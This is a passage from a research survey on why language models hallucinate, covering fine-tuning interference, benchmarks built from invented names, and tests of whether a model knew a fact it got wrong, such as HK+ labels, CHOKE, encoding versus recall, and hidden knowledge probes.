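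This explains the order of the results but not their size. Given the similarities Kaplan and colleagues measured in the model's last layer, the formula implies that a million random identifiers would cause more disturbance than 10,000 name-like places, but they caused less in the experiment. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and claim only that it predicts the order of results.

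Interference of this kind could produce conflations, such as a model assigning Milan to the country of a place with a similar name. But their main measure is lost accuracy, which does not show where the wrong answers came from or prove that the old fact is gone. Kaplan and colleagues note that interference may damage a model's ability to recall a fact without erasing it, in which case the new errors would be errors despite knowledge.

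The researchers disagree about which part of the network is responsible. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, and they blame the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues' results support this view. Updating only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as updating the whole model. Updating only the attention layers caused little forgetting, but it also taught the model almost none of the new facts. Dang and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention to people's names weakened after training on new facts, and weakened more in models that made more errors. This is a correlation, and a change elsewhere in the network could have altered attention as a side effect.

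### How fine-tuning shapes later guesses

Interference explains errors about facts that a model used to know. Guesses about facts it never learned may depend on habits from fine-tuning, as Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that cannot work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common for those questions. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and predict that the model will respond to unfamiliar questions in the same way later.

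They tested the idea by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In the first model's training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second's, half were B and half were C. Both models usually favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

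The same method can teach abstention. In a quiz with short written answers, Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave this reply to unfamiliar test questions. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers regardless of familiarity, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

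In a further experiment, they trained models by reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when abstaining scored 0. With a score of 0 for abstaining, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was better than 60%. The experiment provides the comparison between scoring rules that was missing from Kalai and colleagues' argument about benchmarks, though it used only a single model of 7 billion parameters.

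Gekhman and colleagues also tried labeling unknown facts "I don't know" in the training data. PaLM 2-S then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered every question. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

Kang and colleagues' blind guess seems to conflict with the overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues found, because a model that guessed blindly about strangers would match the no-knowledge baseline, not exceed it. The difference may come from the training examples. Kang and colleagues' models were trained on many questions they could not answer, so they could learn how to respond to them. Zucchet and colleagues' model was trained on the same people repeatedly until it had learned the facts about them, and nothing in its later training resembled a stranger.

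### Real names and invented things

These models are small compared with current chatbots. Zucchet and colleagues' main model has 44 million parameters. Most of the fine-tuning results come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, although Dang and colleagues repeated key tests on one with 32 billion.

The invented facts are also more regular than real ones. Zucchet and colleagues drew every attribute at random, so a name gives no clue to a birthplace. A real surname often suggests a country, so some confidence about an unfamiliar person's birthplace is reasonable. Every invented person also has a unique name, so a famous person's facts can't overshadow those of an obscure namesake, as they can with real people. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because they feared that models might treat them differently from real ones. Kaplan and colleagues' results give this concern some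 support, because the damage varied so much with the form of the invented name. But Dang and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated their question-answering experiments with real facts.

The experiments provide less evidence about fabrication. Each question supplies a name, and the model only has to add a date, a city or an employer. Its errors are therefore distortions, and nothing in the tests prompts it to make up a person or a book. But a model cannot distinguish a person whom the researchers left out of its training text from a name that belongs to nobody. If it confidently gives a birthplace for the first, it will probably do the same for the second, which would be a fabrication.

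## Asking models about things that do not exist

Anyone can test a finished chatbot for fabrication by asking about a made-up animal, company, person or event. The tester records whether the model describes it or replies that it cannot find it. The model has no true answer to misremember, so any description of the thing as real is a fabrication. A model's *false acceptance* rate is the share of invented things it describes as real. The opposite mistake is *false rejection*, when a model declines a question about something real or denies that it exists.

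The test checks only whether a model goes along with an invented name that the user supplies. A model that rejected every such name could still add a nonexistent paper to a reading list. Testers can also combine real names. The HALoGEN benchmark, for example, asks about meetings between historical figures who could not have met.

### How HalluLens makes up its names

For *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) invented nearly 10,000 names in two ways. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they swapped words between real names, producing names such as "Penapis lusitanica". They checked that these names did not appear in their sources, a database of more than 145,000 taxonomic records and a list of 250,000 medicines. For businesses, events and products, they had two language models brainstorm names and a third combine them, producing names such as "Storyhouse", supposedly a bookshop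 in Hong Kong. They used several models because models often recognise their own inventions. They kept a name only if a web search confirmed that nothing by that name existed.

They asked 13 models from 2024 about the names, using ten different phrasings. Another model judged whether each answer treated the thing as real, and it agreed with human judges about 95% of the time. Mistral 7B treated 95% of the mixed names and 78% of the brainstormed ones as real, while Llama 3.1 405B did so for only 11% and 2%. All 13 models treated the mixed names as real more often than the brainstormed ones, although the paper's discussion states the reverse.

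Invented scientific names may be harder to reject because their parts carry information. A Claude model described "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that it could provide little else with confidence. Real plants called *brandegeei* are named after T. S. Brandegee, a botanist who collected in Mexico, so the model may have inferred the origin from the name. Bang and colleagues count such an answer as accepting the name as real, despite its caution.

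### Why one rate is not enough

A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a false acceptance rate of zero. Bang and colleagues therefore also asked the models 5,000 short questions with answers in Wikipedia, which most models have probably seen in training, and counted how often each model declined to answer. The table compares the two rates for five models. The last column is the refusal rate for invented things minus the refusal rate for the Wikipedia questions, calculated from unrounded figures. A model that refused at random would score zero.

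| Model | Describes an invented thing | Declines a Wikipedia question | Difference in refusal rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 64% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 54 |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 8% | 6 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the second-best false acceptance rate of the 13 models, and Mistral 7B has the worst. But Llama refuses most questions of both kinds and Mistral answers most of both, so neither distinguishes well between the two. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o have similar false acceptance rates, but Haiku declines about 15 times as many Wikipedia questions.

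Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, of which 50 are about things that do not exist. At these rates, Llama 3.1 8B would describe about 7 of the invented things and decline 789 of the answerable questions. GPT-4o would describe about 21 of the invented things and decline 39 of the answerable questions. Which model is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The comparison is rough because the Wikipedia questions are about details, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World". A model can decline to answer that question while still treating the music as real. A better control would be to pair each invented name with a real one of the same type and use the same question for both.

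*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses pairs of this kind, such as a real and an invented mineral. On average, the original model gave real things a 0.946 probability of being real and invented things 0.008, a difference of 0.938. After training on confidently written documents about things that do not exist, the difference fell to 0.620. The average for real things had not fallen, so the average for invented things must have risen to about a third.

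### Fourteen models in August 2026

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II*, fixed their scoring rules and main analyses before they collected answers from 14 models. Their 3,000 questions fall into four categories of 750:

- *Fabricated entity* questions concern invented people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works.
- *Post-cutoff* questions concern events after the model's training data ends.
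- *Hyper-niche* questions ask for true but obscure facts.
- *Context-conditioned* questions supply a document and ask for a value that the researchers have blacked out.

Şenol and colleagues describe the fabricated entity questions as a test of "factual gaps", a term from an earlier taxonomy. Everything in this category is invented, although the term suggests real facts that a model never learned. Obscure real facts are in the hyper-niche category.

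Their overall score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, gives a weight of 30% to abstaining or hedging, 45% to avoiding unqualified false answers and 25% to how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. No answer about an invented thing can be correct, so for these questions the first two parts are equal and the formula simplifies:

score = 0.75 × share of answers that abstain or hedge + 0.25 × (1 − average confidence in unqualified answers)

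Scores on invented things ranged from 0.106 to 0.932 (Claude 4 Sonnet), the widest spread of any category. By the formula, whatever confidence the models stated, the lowest-scoring model must have described at least 86% of the invented things without qualification, and Claude 4 Sonnet at most 9%. These limits cannot be compared directly with the HalluLens rates, because a hedged description counts here as restraint.

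They also depend on an automatic classifier that made many mistakes. Two people labelled a sample of 560 answers from all four categories, and compared with their labels, the classifier understated the rate of abstaining and hedging by about 14 percentage points on average, with the gap varying by model family. The same four Claude models had the top overall scores under both sets of labels, so the broad ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves.

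Over all four categories, Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86% of questions, answered 11% wrongly and 3% correctly. The newer Claude 5 Sonnet abstained or hedged on 74%, and answered 16% wrongly and 10% correctly. GPT-5.4-mini abstained or hedged on 28% and answered 63% wrongly. It made no mistakes on 259 questions that came with a document containing the answer, so its errors did not come from an inability to report a fact it was given.

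Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no matched real names. A high score on invented things could therefore reflect good judgement or a general habit of declining to answer. They ran a matched control only for the blacked-out documents, by restoring the missing value. Models withheld an answer 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and gave the right one 99.2% of the time when it was present. Skill at this task did not carry over to invented names. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on the documents and tenth on invented things, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh on the documents and first on invented things.

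Scores on invented things closely followed scores on obscure facts, with a correlation of 0.91 across the models, as one would expect if the models treat both simply as unfamiliar. But declining every unfamiliar question would mean losing some correct answers, since the models answered 23.6% of the hyper-niche questions correctly and without hedging.

### Unfamiliar names and leading questions

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) separates invented names that sound made up, such as "Karvistan", from plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", which a model could identify as fake only by knowing history. It also includes real places with unusual names, such as Vanuatu. A model that judged names by their sound would do well on Karvistan but might accept the treaty and reject Vanuatu.

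Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested whether models treat invented things differently from rare real ones. They made 62,411 terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones, and kept only those with no exact match in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. For comparison, they chose rare real things, which appear at most 15 times in the collection, and common ones, which appear at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rate on invented things correlated at 0.76 with the rate on rare things and at 0.32 with the rate on common ones.

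This comes close to comparing invented things with real ones about which a model has equally little information. It suggests that unfamiliarity matters more than nonexistence, but a correlation does not prove that the rates are equal, because models might still reject invented things more often than rare ones under every condition. The models that rejected the most inventions also tended to abstain more on common things.

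Something can be missing from the collection and still exist, because the text ends in 2023 and misses names coined later. Some invented terms also have an obvious meaning. PhantomBench lists "levamisole dermatitis" as an invented term, but levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions. A model that explained the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole would be making a sensible inference, yet Jung and Gonen count any information about an invented term as hallucination.

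Models also accepted inventions more often when the question presupposed that they were real ("Where was X discovered?") than when it asked whether they were ("Does X exist?"). The six main models, all fairly small, accepted 16.2% of the inventions when asked whether each existed and 33.4% when asked what each meant. The gap was much larger for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on its low reasoning setting. It accepted 4% of invented terms when asked whether they existed and 73% when asked about a place.

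GPT-OSS-20B must therefore have described many of the same terms that it rejected when asked directly. It may have known that these terms did not exist and described them anyway, or it may answer "no" to direct questions about any unfamiliar name. Asking it directly about rare real terms would help distinguish these explanations. Questions that presuppose a term exists do not always lead to more fabrication. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 14% of invented terms when asked whether they existed and only 1% when asked for a date.

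More capable models do not always do better on this test. In the Qwen 3 family, false acceptance mostly fell as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. When asked for the location of an invented event or other named thing, the 14-billion-parameter model accepted 16% of the inventions and the 32-billion-parameter model accepted 43%. Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical model, accepted 47% of invented medical terms, while its general counterpart accepted 90%. But the legal model SaulLM accepted 90% of invented legal terms, up from 64% for the model it was built from.

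Jung and Gonen checked 64 answers in which models had abstained and found that 17% still gave false information about something related.

### Rates for current models

The most direct evidence on newer models comes from *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how much models know about particular people and projects, using invented researchers, founders, medallists and papers as a baseline. Frontier models declined to recognise nearly all of the invented entries, and most of the remaining false recognition came from smaller open models. The baseline scores are near zero, but they do not give a false acceptance rate, because the scoring credits only facts that a judge can verify, and a model that made up an entire career for an invented researcher would still score about zero.

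Developers and testing companies more often publish results for questions about real facts, where both distortions and fabrications count as errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor on closed-book questions. The new model abstained less often and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Users would notice this change, but the net score does not show it, since it was only slightly lower and within the margin of error.

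AA-Omniscience, a factual test by the company Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The rest are mostly abstentions. Because the rate excludes correct answers, a model that answered 60% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 50% would be wrong on 20% of all questions. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, lists rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2.

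In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2% on a revised version of the test, the lowest of any model with at least 45% correct answers (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives its overall score as 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. If that score is still the percentage of correct answers minus wrong ones, as in the original version, the two figures imply that the model answered about 56% of the questions correctly and 2% wrongly, and abstained on the other 42%. Its low error rate would then depend on frequent abstention, and it may have abstained on some facts it could have recalled.

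Error rates do not always fall with each release. In late October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI reported that the update made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six measures, though fewer than the August model.

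Chatbots with web search may do better on invented names than these closed-book results suggest. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helped commercial chatbots reject invented names, probably because the searches found nothing. But a search for an obscure real thing may also find very little, especially in languages other than English, so the chatbot could wrongly reject it.

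## Testing whether a model knew the fact it got wrong

A chatbot's error rate does not show how many of its wrong answers it could have got right. Suppose someone asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The answer is Oasis, but the chatbot replies "the Stone Roses". This is a distortion, since both bands and the club are real. The model may never have learned that Oasis played its first gig there, or it may have learned this and failed to produce it.

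Researchers can't look up a fact in a model's parameters as they would in a database, so they test for it indirectly. They search the training text for the fact, ask the question again with different prompts, have the model complete the passage that the fact came from, or train a classifier on the model's internal state. These tests rely on different standards for what counts as knowledge and can give conflicting results for the same answer.

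### Searching the training text

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models to prompts in nine areas. They then searched large collections of text for possible sources of some of the errors, which they sorted into three types:

- *Type A*: the training text contained the correct fact.
- *Type B*: it contained a false version, or a statement that becomes misleading out of context.
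- *Type C*: it contained neither.

An error can be both Type A and Type B. For example, training text may include both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites claiming he was born in Kenya.

In one task, models had to say whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The right answer was always no, so a model that named a senator got that person's education wrong, which is a distortion. For the Llama models, the text that Ravichander and colleagues searched commonly included the senator's actual college, so many of these errors were Type A.

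Another task asked about famous meetings between people whose lifetimes did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Describing such a meeting is a fabrication. GPT-4 accepted only 3 of about 1,500 meetings, but Llama 2 13B accepted 410. For three of the models that made this mistake often, the researchers checked 100 errors and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably not copied the meetings from a false source. Type A had a looser meaning in this task, because it required only that the text give both people's dates of birth and death, and a model would still have to work out from these that the two could not have met.

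In a third task, the models wrote Python programs, and the researchers checked whether the packages (published bundles of code) they imported appeared in Python's official index. Depending on the model, between 38% and 72% of the unlisted names occurred in the text collections, which makes them Type B. Some were files in a programmer's own project, and others were discontinued packages or parts of larger packages. A few were not really mistakes, such as "rest_framework", which several models imported. This is the correct name in code for a package that the index lists as "djangorestframework".

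Ravichander and colleagues also call Type C errors "fabrication", but their category differs from describing something that does not exist. A package that nobody has published is a fabrication even if the model picked up the name from someone's private code, which makes the error Type B. Giving a senator a college that no document connects with her is a distortion, though it could be a Type C error.

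Of the models in these searches, only OLMo has public training data. For the Llama models and OpenAI's models, the researchers searched public collections that may resemble the real training text. A fact missing from such a collection could still have been stated or implied in the training text.

Even finding the fact in the right text shows only that the model had a chance to learn it. The experiments with invented biographies showed that a model may need to be trained on a fact many times to learn it, and may still fail to recall it afterward. A Type A error can therefore occur whether or not the model learned the fact.

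### Asking again under other prompts

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues label errors from ignorance HK− and errors despite knowledge HK+, where HK stands for hallucination and knowledge. To build their dataset, they asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model tried each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. It always chose the most probable token in one attempt and answered with some randomness in the other five. They counted the model as knowing the answer if it was right all six times and labelled the question HK− if it was never right. They left out questions that it got right only some of the time.

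They then asked the known questions again in four other settings. The percentages are the range of error rates across the three models and two collections.

| Setting | What the prompt contains | Known questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | An instruction to be factual and precise | 4–12% |
| Persona | A request for help in the voice of some character | 4–13% |
| Alice-Bob | A story, with spelling mistakes, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test | 4–14% |
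| Snowballing | Three worked examples with wrong answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H | 11–24% |

These errors are HK+, meaning that the model made them despite knowing the answer. The rates are shares of the questions that a model had answered correctly six times, so they do not show what share of all errors are HK+.

The instruction to be factual may not have caused the mistakes, because the truthful setting also had only one worked example instead of three. In the snowballing setting, the model may be continuing a pattern of wrong answers rather than failing to recall the right one.

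Simhi and colleagues also tried to correct 500 errors of each kind by adding another instruction to be factual. This fixed 9% to 51% of the HK+ errors, depending on the model, collection and setting, but only 1% to 3% of the HK− errors. The comparison is partly circular, because they had selected HK+ questions that the model could answer under some prompt and HK− questions that it could not. Still, it shows that the results of six attempts under one prompt can help predict which errors a different prompt might fix.

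They also found evidence inside the models for this division. They trained a simple linear classifier, or *probe*, on each model's internal state to sort answers into HK−, HK+ and correct. Its accuracy was well above chance, so the internal states behind the two kinds of error differ at least partly. In another test, a classifier trained on errors from one setting could predict errors in another. The classifiers might do worse on questions left out of the dataset, such as those a model answers correctly two or three times out of six.

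### Confident errors despite knowledge

A cheaper test would be to look at the model's confidence. If a model hesitated whenever it was about to give a wrong answer to a question it could answer, a low probability would reveal the problem. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for exceptions, which they call CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". An answer counts as CHOKE if it passes three checks:

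- The model gives the right answer in all six attempts under a neutral prompt.
- It gives a wrong answer under a slightly different prompt, such as the Alice-Bob story or a child's request for help with a school project.
- Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and *semantic entropy*, which is low when repeated answers nearly all mean the same thing. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

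Between 10% and 40% of the errors that models made despite knowing the fact were above the certainty threshold. For the base version of Mistral-7B, that threshold was a probability of about 0.5, which is well short of certainty. But in the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. The Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters had similar or slightly higher certainty in its errors compared with the 9-billion-parameter model.

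Simhi and colleagues checked whether these cases were random noise by comparing the confident errors under the child's request with those under the Alice-Bob story. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under either prompt did so under both. Random samples of the model's errors overlapped by about 4%.

A model's confidence therefore cannot show whether it lacked a fact or knew it and still got it wrong. Zucchet and colleagues found that a model can be overconfident about people it has never encountered, and the CHOKE results show that it can be confidently wrong about facts it has given correctly six times. A system that abstains only when its confidence is low will miss errors of both kinds.

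### Completing the original passage

Asking a question six times can also miss facts that a model has stored but can produce only in certain contexts. An *encoded fact* is one that the model can reproduce in at least one favourable context, such as the passage it came from. *Recall* means producing an encoded fact in answer to an ordinary question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately using WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each fact.

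One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test encoding, the researchers gave the model the opening of the article on Love and Money, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. They also gave it the same text followed by a question, because some chatbots answer questions better than they continue articles.

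To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two were *direct*, with the same answer as the gap in the passage (who was the bassist?). Two were *reverse*, with that answer included in the question (which band did Paterson form with three members of Friends Again?). In each direction, one question kept close to Wikipedia's wording and the other used everyday language.

The model answered every question eight times. The grade for a question is the fraction of answers that were correct, excluding vague answers and refusals. A model counts as encoding a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks, and as knowing the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions. The researchers tested knowledge with and without *thinking*, the intermediate text a model generates before its answer. They always tested encoding without thinking, so that the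 model could not reason its way to the missing words.

Each fact then falls into one of five profiles for each model:

- *Direct recall*: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- *Recall with thinking*: it encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- *Recall failure*: it encodes the fact but does not know it even with thinking.
- *Encoding failure*: it neither encodes nor knows the fact.
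- *Inference without encoding*: it fails both passage tasks but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and graded more than 4 million answers. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
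|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, which newer releases have since replaced, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. GPT-5.2 encoded 92%. Without thinking, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts. With thinking, the figure fell to 11% or 12%, so most of their remaining failures were on facts they had encoded. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, failed mostly because it had not encoded the facts.

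### Which facts are hard to recall

Rare facts were the hardest to recall, even for models that encoded them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking.

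GPT-5 also did worse on reverse questions, answering them correctly for 74% of the facts it encoded, compared with 82.9% for direct questions. This resembles the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. But when the questions were multiple-choice, with four options, the reverse ones were no harder than the direct ones. The models had apparently learned the connection well enough to recognise the answer, but could not always produce it.

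Using everyday wording instead of Wikipedia's made no significant difference. This does not contradict the HK+ results, because Simhi and colleagues changed only the text around a question.

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which left a gap of 2 points between the two. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without thinking.

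It is not obvious why thinking should help with the facts in WikiProfile, which involve only one step. Models trained to think gave the right answer in a larger share of their attempts when they did so, which suggests that thinking does not just make answers more varied and so give a model more chances of being right. The Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right every time.

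Alternatively, a model might work out the answer from other facts. In that case, thinking should also help with facts the model does not encode, but it recovered less than 20% of those. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. The evidence is not decisive, because a model that does not encode one fact about a band probably also lacks the related facts needed to work it out.

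### Does completing a passage prove knowledge?

The passages have a median length of 100 words, which could help a model guess. An article might name a musician's bandmates, home city and record label before the gap. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that were hard to guess, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of them, so the passages do not simply reveal the answers. But a stronger model can make better use of the same clues. Passages about events after the end of the training data would be a good check, because a model could only complete them correctly by guessing.

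The choice of Wikipedia is probably a bigger problem. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when selecting training text, and even the rare facts in WikiProfile come from subjects with their own articles. The founding date of a village school may appear on one web page or none. Kalai and colleagues' theory is about facts like this, and the 95% to 98% figure does not measure how many of them a model encodes. The results show that ignorance causes few of the strongest models' errors on Wikipedia facts, but it may cause most of their errors on more obscure subjects.

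The standard for knowing a fact is also stricter than the standard for encoding it, since a model has to answer all four questions correctly to know a fact but pass only one of two passage tasks to encode it. GPT-5 answered all four questions correctly for about 65% of the facts it encoded, and both direct questions for 82.9%. So for about half of the facts it was counted as unable to recall without thinking, it had answered the direct questions correctly and failed only on the reverse ones. The headline figure therefore overstates the share of facts that a user would fail to get by asking an ordinary direct question.

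The gap between encoding and recall does not depend on the exact threshold. With stricter thresholds, including one that required almost every attempt to be correct, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts but failed to recall many of them. Reverse questions were also harder when the analysis was not limited to encoded facts.

A model may encode a fact and still be unable to use it to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, for example, could recite biographies but not answer questions about them. This problem seems less severe in large chatbots, since thinking before they answer lets them recover about half of the facts they fail to recall directly.

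### Ranking answers by the model's internal state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set a standard that does not require the model to produce the answer at all. They say that a model knows a fact to the extent that some score computed from it ranks right answers above wrong ones:

knowledge of a fact = correctly ranked pairs ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

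The score can be *external*, using only the probabilities of the model's outputs, or *internal*, using the calculations behind them. If the best internal score ranks answers better than any external one, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call *hidden knowledge*.

The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the right answer to its answers if it was missing. For the internal score, they trained a linear classifier on separate questions to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was correct.

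One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These scores are for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
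| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probabilities rank three pairs correctly, since "Volvo" has a higher probability than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" has a higher probability than none. The classifier ranks all eight correctly. The researchers also asked the model whether each answer was true and used the probability that it would reply "True" as an external score. This score ranks five pairs correctly but is the same for "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group".

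For every model and type of question, the internal score was better than the best external one. The average relative advantage was 40%, equivalent, for example, to ranking 70% of the pairs correctly instead of 50%. It ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 generated answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the right answer was not among the 1,000. Counting only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1% lowers the figure to 7.2%. Gekhman and colleagues compare these cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The HK− and HK+ scheme would attribute these errors to ignorance, because a model that fails 1,000 times would almost certainly fail all six attempts.

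The 9% may overstate the number of hidden facts, because some of the perfect rankings could be luck. If a model's attempts produce only four different wrong answers, as with the Volvo B58, a random ranking would put a single right answer first one time in five. The researchers kept the tested facts out of the classifier's training, so it cannot have learned them there, but it might use general clues to what makes an answer plausible. In the Volvo example, both right answers repeat a word from the question. Luck and clues of this kind are unlikely to explain, however, why the classifier did better for every model and type of question.

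Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. Choosing the answer the classifier scored highest among the 1,000 generated answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them, but the models often failed to generate it.

### The Boardwalk question in each test

Calderon and colleagues use the Boardwalk club as an illustration and do not report any model's answer to the question. The results in the following table are therefore hypothetical, but a single model could produce all of them.

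| Test | Imaginary result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training text | An article states that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk. | Type A |
| Ask the question six times | The model never answers "Oasis". | HK−, an error from ignorance |
| Complete an article about Oasis | The model supplies "the Boardwalk" in seven of eight attempts. | Encoded |
| Ask direct and reverse questions without thinking | It names the club when asked about Oasis, but not Oasis when asked about the club. | Not directly recalled |
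| Ask the same questions with thinking | It answers all four correctly in most attempts. | Recall with thinking |
| Rank possible answers with a classifier | "Oasis" scores higher than every wrong answer. | Hidden knowledge |

If the model instead answered "Oasis" in three of the six attempts, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues would leave the question out. If it answered "Oasis" all six times and "the Stone Roses" only when a child asked, the error would be HK+. It would also be CHOKE if the model gave the wrong answer with enough confidence.

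The label HK− is the weakest in the table because it depends on the model's failure under a single prompt. A correct answer in a suitable test is good evidence of knowledge, but a wrong answer may only mean that the test was too hard. Researchers find more knowledge with easier tests, so the share of errors they blame on ignorance depends partly on how thoroughly they test for knowledge. Easier tests also produce more false positives. If the article about Oasis mentioned Manchester clubs of the early 1990s, a model might complete the sentence correctly without having learned the fact.

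The most useful test for deciding what to do about an error may be the one closest to the planned remedy. If a developer can let the model think before answering, the relevant test is whether the model recalls the fact after thinking. A company that can only change the prompt needs to know whether some prompt produces the right answer, and knowledge that only a classifier can detect doesn't help it.

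None of these studies sorts errors both by whether the model knew the fact and by whether it fabricated something or distorted something real. The question-answering experiments compare each answer with the correct one but do not record whether a wrong answer names something real. A model that credited the Boardwalk gig to an invented band would get the same mark as one that named the Stone Roses. Ravichander and colleagues' three tasks come closest, since the errors about senators were distortions and the meetings were fabrications. But the tasks differ in subject and in what counts as Type A, so they cannot show whether fabrication goes with ignorance more often than distortion does.

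## What happens inside the model

If a model can complete a passage with a fact but cannot give that fact when asked for it, something goes wrong between the stored fact and the answer. Interpretability researchers look for where this happens by reading and altering the numbers the model computes as it answers.

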